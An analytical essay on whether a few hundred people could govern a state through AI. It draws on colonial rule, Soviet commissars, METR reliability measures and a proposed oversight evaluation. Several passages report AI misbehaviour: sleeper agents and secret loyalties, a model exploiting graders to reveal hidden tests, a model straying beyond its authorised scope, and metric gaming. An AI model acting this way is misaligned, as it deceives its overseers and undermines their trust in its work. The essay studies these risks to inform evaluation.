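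The thin line lasted partly because it attempted so little. *Masters of all they surveyed?*, a Times Higher Education review of Kirk-Greene's study, describes a sometimes brutal government competent to do little more than maintain law and order. In the relief-factor model's terms, colonial rulers made few decisions and tolerated a high final error rate. Their example therefore doesn't show that a few hundred people would be enough to control a million fines and journeys every day.

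### Soviet commissars

The Red Army used far closer supervision. In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed trained officers and had to take them largely from the defeated tsar's army, recruiting nearly 50,000 over the next two years. They did not trust these men, so they placed a political commissar beside each commander from the regiment upwards, and an order was valid only if both had signed it. The army grew to about five million, but each commissar's span of control was roughly one commander.

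Commissars could miss a betrayal. In July 1918, Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the eastern front, turned his troops against the government despite the commissars around him. The revolt ended within days, when local Bolsheviks killed him. Commissars could also overrule a commander who was right, just as reviewers can reverse a correct decision.

In May 1942, Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, was Moscow's representative on the Kerch peninsula in Crimea and repeatedly interfered with the general in charge. A smaller German force destroyed three Soviet armies there, and Stalin demoted Mekhlis. The defeat had other causes too, but the Soviet leadership clearly found that sharing command between officers and commissars, the army's political officers, made the army less effective. It moved towards a single commander from 1925, but restored commissars' full powers in 1937 and again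 after the German invasion in 1941, both times because it feared disloyalty. It removed those powers in 1940, and for good in October 1942, because it needed competence.

### When the subordinates are machines

Colonial officials and commissars supervised people who could correct some of their rulers' mistakes without being asked. A chief who received an absurd order might delay it or apply it only where it made sense, because he had to live among the people it affected. An AI system that applies the same order to a million cases may have no such reason to hesitate, and the core has to find the mistake itself. Small cores therefore probably look more capable in the historical record than they would be with AI, because their subordinates corrected many mistakes that never reached the core's records.

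The ruler may get AI subordinates that do not mutiny over pay, religion or the treatment of their relatives. The British needed one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers because they expected they might have to fight the Indian troops. A human core of 500 could not outfight armed robots at any plausible ratio, so it would depend on technical control and on the few people who exercise it.

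AI might still refuse because its developers built it to. Forethought expects that AI systems "won't be slavishly loyal" to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. It recommends that developers prohibit helping with coups, both in the documents that define a model's behaviour and in government contracts. It also argues that a leader acting alone could not remove contract terms that are technically enforced.

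When ten thousand clerks receive an order to cancel every travel permit in a rebellious town, some obey, some stall and some resign. Copies of one AI model will mostly behave alike, so they will cancel either nearly all the permits or nearly none. If the AI refused, the core's 500 members could cancel perhaps 30,000 permits by hand in a day at their usual pace, but they would have no time to review anything else.

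The AI could also obey somebody else. Forethought warns of *secret loyalties*, in which a system appears to serve its owner while advancing another person's aims, and notes that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. As a proof of concept, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. The ruler could face something like a mutiny in which every soldier changes sides at once, and a core that reviews ordinary decisions would see no sign of it beforehand.

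A ruler who trained or modified his own AI might avoid developers' refusals and foreign loyalties. But he would need specialists to do that work, and they would have the most dangerous access.

### The people outside the core

Even a perfectly loyal core depends on people who keep the machines running. The count below for the invented state uses made-up numbers of posts and machines. It assumes, as in the Waymo calculation, that filling one post day and night takes 4.8 employees.

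| Work | Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Two sites with 15 posts each, day and night | 144 |
| Networks and control rooms | 20 posts, day and night | 96 |
| Power stations and grid | 100 posts, day and night | 480 |
| Cameras and terminals | 100,000 devices, one visit each every two years, 880 visits per technician per year | 57 |
| Vehicles and robots | 5,000 machines, one mechanic for every 25 | 200 |
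| Maintaining and retraining the AI | Specialists on ordinary hours | 50 |

The total is about 1,030 people, twice the size of the core. If each had a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any year, about ten would defect annually, although most could do little alone. The total excludes people who deliver fuel, build replacement chips abroad or grow the technicians' food.

It also assumes that machines carry out the arrests. Forethought says that robots able to match people at all physical tasks still need significant technological progress. It cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour, which could fall below one dollar with mass production, but a lower cost does not help if the robot cannot search a house. AI could therefore replace the ruler's clerks well before it replaces his police. If the AI ordered 1,000 arrests a day and each took two officers three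 hours, the state would need 1,000 officers on duty for six hours each. These officers could still refuse by warning the suspect or pretending they could not find the address.

Whether the technicians keep a real veto is disputed. Berkowitz thought they had less reason to refuse than a secret policeman, and Forethought expects AI to make strikes ineffective. But hybrid enforcement could arrive while technicians are still needed for jobs such as replacing a burnt-out transformer.

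Past strikes support both views. In May 1974, power workers in Northern Ireland cut electricity output during a strike against the region's power-sharing government, which collapsed after two weeks. The strikers also had armed groups manning barricades, so the power cuts alone did not bring the government down. In August 1981, more than 12,000 American air traffic controllers walked out, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. They were just as skilled as the power workers, but the government kept a reduced service going with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had stayed at work.

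A veto therefore depends on whether the machines stop before the ruler can replace or coerce the people who maintain them. If 2 per cent of servers failed each month and nobody repaired them, about 89 per cent would still work after six months, which would give the ruler plenty of time to train replacement technicians. A power cut would stop the servers at once, or when the backup generators ran out of fuel, but the strikers' own homes and hospitals would lose power too. The technicians would also have to agree to strike while the AI they maintain watches for organisers.

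## How current AI reliability compares with what is needed

The 1 per cent error rate for the invented state's AI is an assumption. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for AI that handles a police state's paperwork, and the closest measurements come from other work, mostly programming.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its *80 per cent time horizon* is the length at which METR expects it to succeed four times in five. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80 per cent horizon at about three hours.

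METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people, and finds where the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent. The 16 hours therefore measure the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long anyone can safely leave it alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

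Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at programming. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

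Both of METR's success rates are well below 99 per cent. Suppose the ruler gives the AI three-hour investigations and it gets 20 per cent of them wrong. At the rates used earlier for a well-chosen queue, supervision removes 57.6 per cent of these errors, so about 8.5 per cent of the investigations still end badly. Reducing that to 0.5 per cent would mean removing 97.5 per cent of the errors, which requires every stage of supervision to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. At the earlier rates, a ruler who tolerates 0.5 per cent could only use AI that is wrong no more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

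### Why short decisions may be more reliable

Most bulk work takes far less than three hours per decision. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could each take some. In a long task, one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a task-ending mistake in every six minutes of work. An 80 per cent chance of finishing a three-hour task then implies a success rate of 0.8^(1/30), or about 99.3 per cent, for each of the 30 six-minute stretches. The error rate for a six-minute decision would be about 0.7 per cent.

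However, the assumption of a constant risk does not fit METR's figures very well. It implies a 50 per cent horizon of a little over nine hours, whereas METR's estimate is at least 16. A logistic curve through METR's two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives an error rate of about 1.5 per cent for a six-minute task and a 99 per cent horizon of just under four minutes. If the true 50 per cent horizon is above 16 hours, the curve gives a higher error rate and a shorter 99 per cent horizon.

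The two methods give 0.7 and 1.5 per cent, on either side of the ruler's limit of 1.2 per cent. METR's figures therefore don't show whether current AI is good enough for six-minute decisions, even if those decisions resembled programming. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An average can also hide kinds of cases that the AI nearly always gets wrong. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the invented state, the AI might handle ordinary permits perfectly and get nearly every permit for a divorced parent wrong. A ruler could tolerate that more easily than the same number of scattered errors, because random audits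 would expose the pattern and the core could take those cases away from the AI.

Short decisions can still be hard, though. Good models got more than a quarter of Chatrath and colleagues' brief clinical questions wrong. A clerk may need only six minutes for a permit because she has worked in the district for 20 years. METR's human testers have no such background, and METR compares its tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole. Deciding a parking fine from a clear photograph is fairly close to what METR measures, while deciding whether a student is dangerous is closer to the philosophical arguments.

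METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates across these areas but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The horizon for permits could therefore be much longer or shorter than the one for software.

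AI reliability is probably rising. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, leading models had a 50 per cent horizon of around 110 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the 99 per cent horizon is a little under four minutes and doubles at one of those speeds, it will reach an hour in roughly 16 to 28 months. This estimate builds one extrapolation on another, so it is only a rough guide to how fast reliability could change.

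The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes such projections in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them. He writes that inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. One reply is that researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which holds down the measured success rate. But Naam's real-world data may still be the better guide for a ruler, whose orders are also messy.

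### How much help agents need

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined tasks that its researchers had given to programming agents. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear results. The figure covers only successes, so the share of all attempts that succeeded without help must have been even further below half.

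OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents completed 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13 per cent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23 to 46 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that some of this improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

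Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Without help, they completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a model's training but only 25 per cent of assignments to write code for running finished models. Monitoring is probably the closest of these to watching a stream of reports from cameras and checkpoints, and agents still failed or needed help with about one in five monitoring assignments.

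Counting interventions also misses cases where people should have helped but did not. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's researchers are unusually well placed to notice such mistakes because they set the tasks and know what they wanted. A member of the human core is less well placed because they have to judge work that an AI did for somebody else.

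OpenAI's researchers nevertheless supervise a lot of machine work. Infobae reports that in October each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, and that two-thirds ran four or more agents at once at busy times. Running time does not show how much of the output anyone checked. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous work. Both companies have plenty of money and a strong interest in automating their own research, so neglect is unlikely to explain why their agents still need help.

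### Staying within instructions

An agent can also finish a task by means its owner has forbidden. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR adds that its prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

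A ruler would have similar trouble. If he told the AI to reduce the number of unpaid fines, it might cancel them instead of collecting them, and his daily figures would still improve.

OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes the decision to the model not reliably staying within its authorised scope in internal tests. There is no published figure for how often it strayed, but OpenAI judged the problem serious enough to hold the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about seven weeks after the news about its predecessor.

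Actions outside the AI's task are also harder to supervise than bad decisions within it. If an AI wrongly grants a permit, that decision is among those a reviewer can check. If it also changes somebody's address in another database, that change may never appear among those decisions, and a reviewer could have almost no chance of seeing it.

### Testing the whole arrangement

These measurements describe an AI system alone or with whoever was using it. To find out whether a few supervisors could make it dependable, an evaluator would have to test the AI and the supervisors together. Zhu and Cai similarly treat any agent's test result as describing the model together with its surrounding software, its environment and whoever gives it authority, since changing the software alone can change the result.

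An evaluator could run the test without involving coercion, for example by inventing a town library where AI decides thousands of daily requests to waive late fees, extend loans or book rooms, and a few reviewers supervise it. Someone would play the library's owner and record the right answer to every case in advance. The reviewers and the AI would get the written rules and a short account of the owner's preferences. Part of the standard would be known only to the owner, as it would be to a ruler.

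The evaluator could measure the detection rate, d, by replacing some correct decisions with wrong ones and counting how many of the wrong ones reviewers recognise. To measure the timely correction rate, c, the evaluator could set a deadline for each case, after which the decision is final, and count how many wrong decisions reviewers correct in time. The evaluator should also count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse.

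The reach rate, q, is harder to measure. If the evaluator changes a decision after the AI has made it, the AI's stated confidence still refers to the original decision, so the test reveals little about whether the AI escalates its own errors. The evaluator instead needs cases that lead the AI to make errors itself, such as a file containing a misleading letter, and must then track whether an audit, an escalation or a complaint brings each error to a reviewer.

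Measuring d to within about five percentage points takes around 400 errors, or more if reviewers differ a lot. If one case in a hundred is wrong, reviewers have to check 40,000 cases to see that many errors, which takes 4,000 hours at six minutes per case. If 27 per cent of cases are wrong, 1,500 cases and 150 hours are enough. The evaluator cannot save time by planting extra errors in the random sample, because people notice errors more readily when errors are common.

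The evaluator would then vary the workload and session length. Reviewers could handle 30 cases a day in one week and 120 in another, in both short and long sessions. The test should last for weeks, so that the approval fatigue Mitchell and colleagues describe has time to develop. It should also include a surge in requests that brings unfamiliar cases, such as a flood that destroys thousands of borrowed books in one afternoon, because tripling the number of ordinary requests would test only the reviewers' speed.

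Comparing the hybrid arrangement with two alternatives would show whether it is worth having. In the first, the AI decides every case alone. In the second, people decide without AI, once with the same number of staff as the hybrid and once with enough staff to handle all the cases.

| What the evaluator finds | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Final error rate is no lower than with AI alone | The reviewers add at least as many errors as they remove |
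| Final error rate is higher than with a full staff of people | The AI saves labour at the price of more mistakes, which may still suit an owner who can tolerate them |
| The same few people, without AI, leave fewer cases wrong or undecided | The AI is not good enough for this work |
| One of q, d and c is much lower than the other two | That stage limits the benefit of supervision |
| Reviewers remove the same share of errors when their caseload doubles | Each could supervise more AI systems |
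| Reviewers remove a much smaller share when their caseload doubles | The limit lies between the two caseloads |
| Corrections come too late during the surge | The core is too small for its peak load, even if it copes on ordinary days |
| Detection falls over several weeks | A short test would overstate the value of supervision |
| Final error rate differs clearly from the formula's prediction | The formula leaves out something important, such as a reviewer who fixes a whole group of errors at once |

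No published evaluation appears to have tested all of this together on tasks relevant to power concentration, though existing research covers separate parts. METR tests AI without supervisors, and Trinh and colleagues measured how often agents ask for details they lack. Anthropic measured how often busy testers refuse one dangerous command. Waymo's experience during a blackout showed what a surge can do to a queue, but not how many wrong answers the assistants gave.

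An evaluator could use these results to choose realistic test conditions and guess which stage will be weakest. Multiplying the results would be misleading, because they come from different tasks with different kinds of errors. People who miss a dangerous command while programming may be better or worse at spotting a wrong travel permit.

Experiments on teams of people and AI, such as those by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, come closer. But the teams answer a fixed set of questions, without the backlogs, deadlines and long weeks that would strain a small core.

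The library also has gaps as a test. It gives an AI no reason to refuse an order, so evaluators would have to measure refusals separately. They could pay some applicants to try to trick the library, but those applicants would be a weak substitute for an opposition that learns from every arrest. No ethical experiment could make reviewers fear prison for a mistake, either.

A bad result would therefore be more informative than a good one. If the arrangement cannot run a library with mostly honest applicants, it would probably do worse at governing people who resist it. That conclusion would apply only to the model tested, and a newer model could overturn it within a year.
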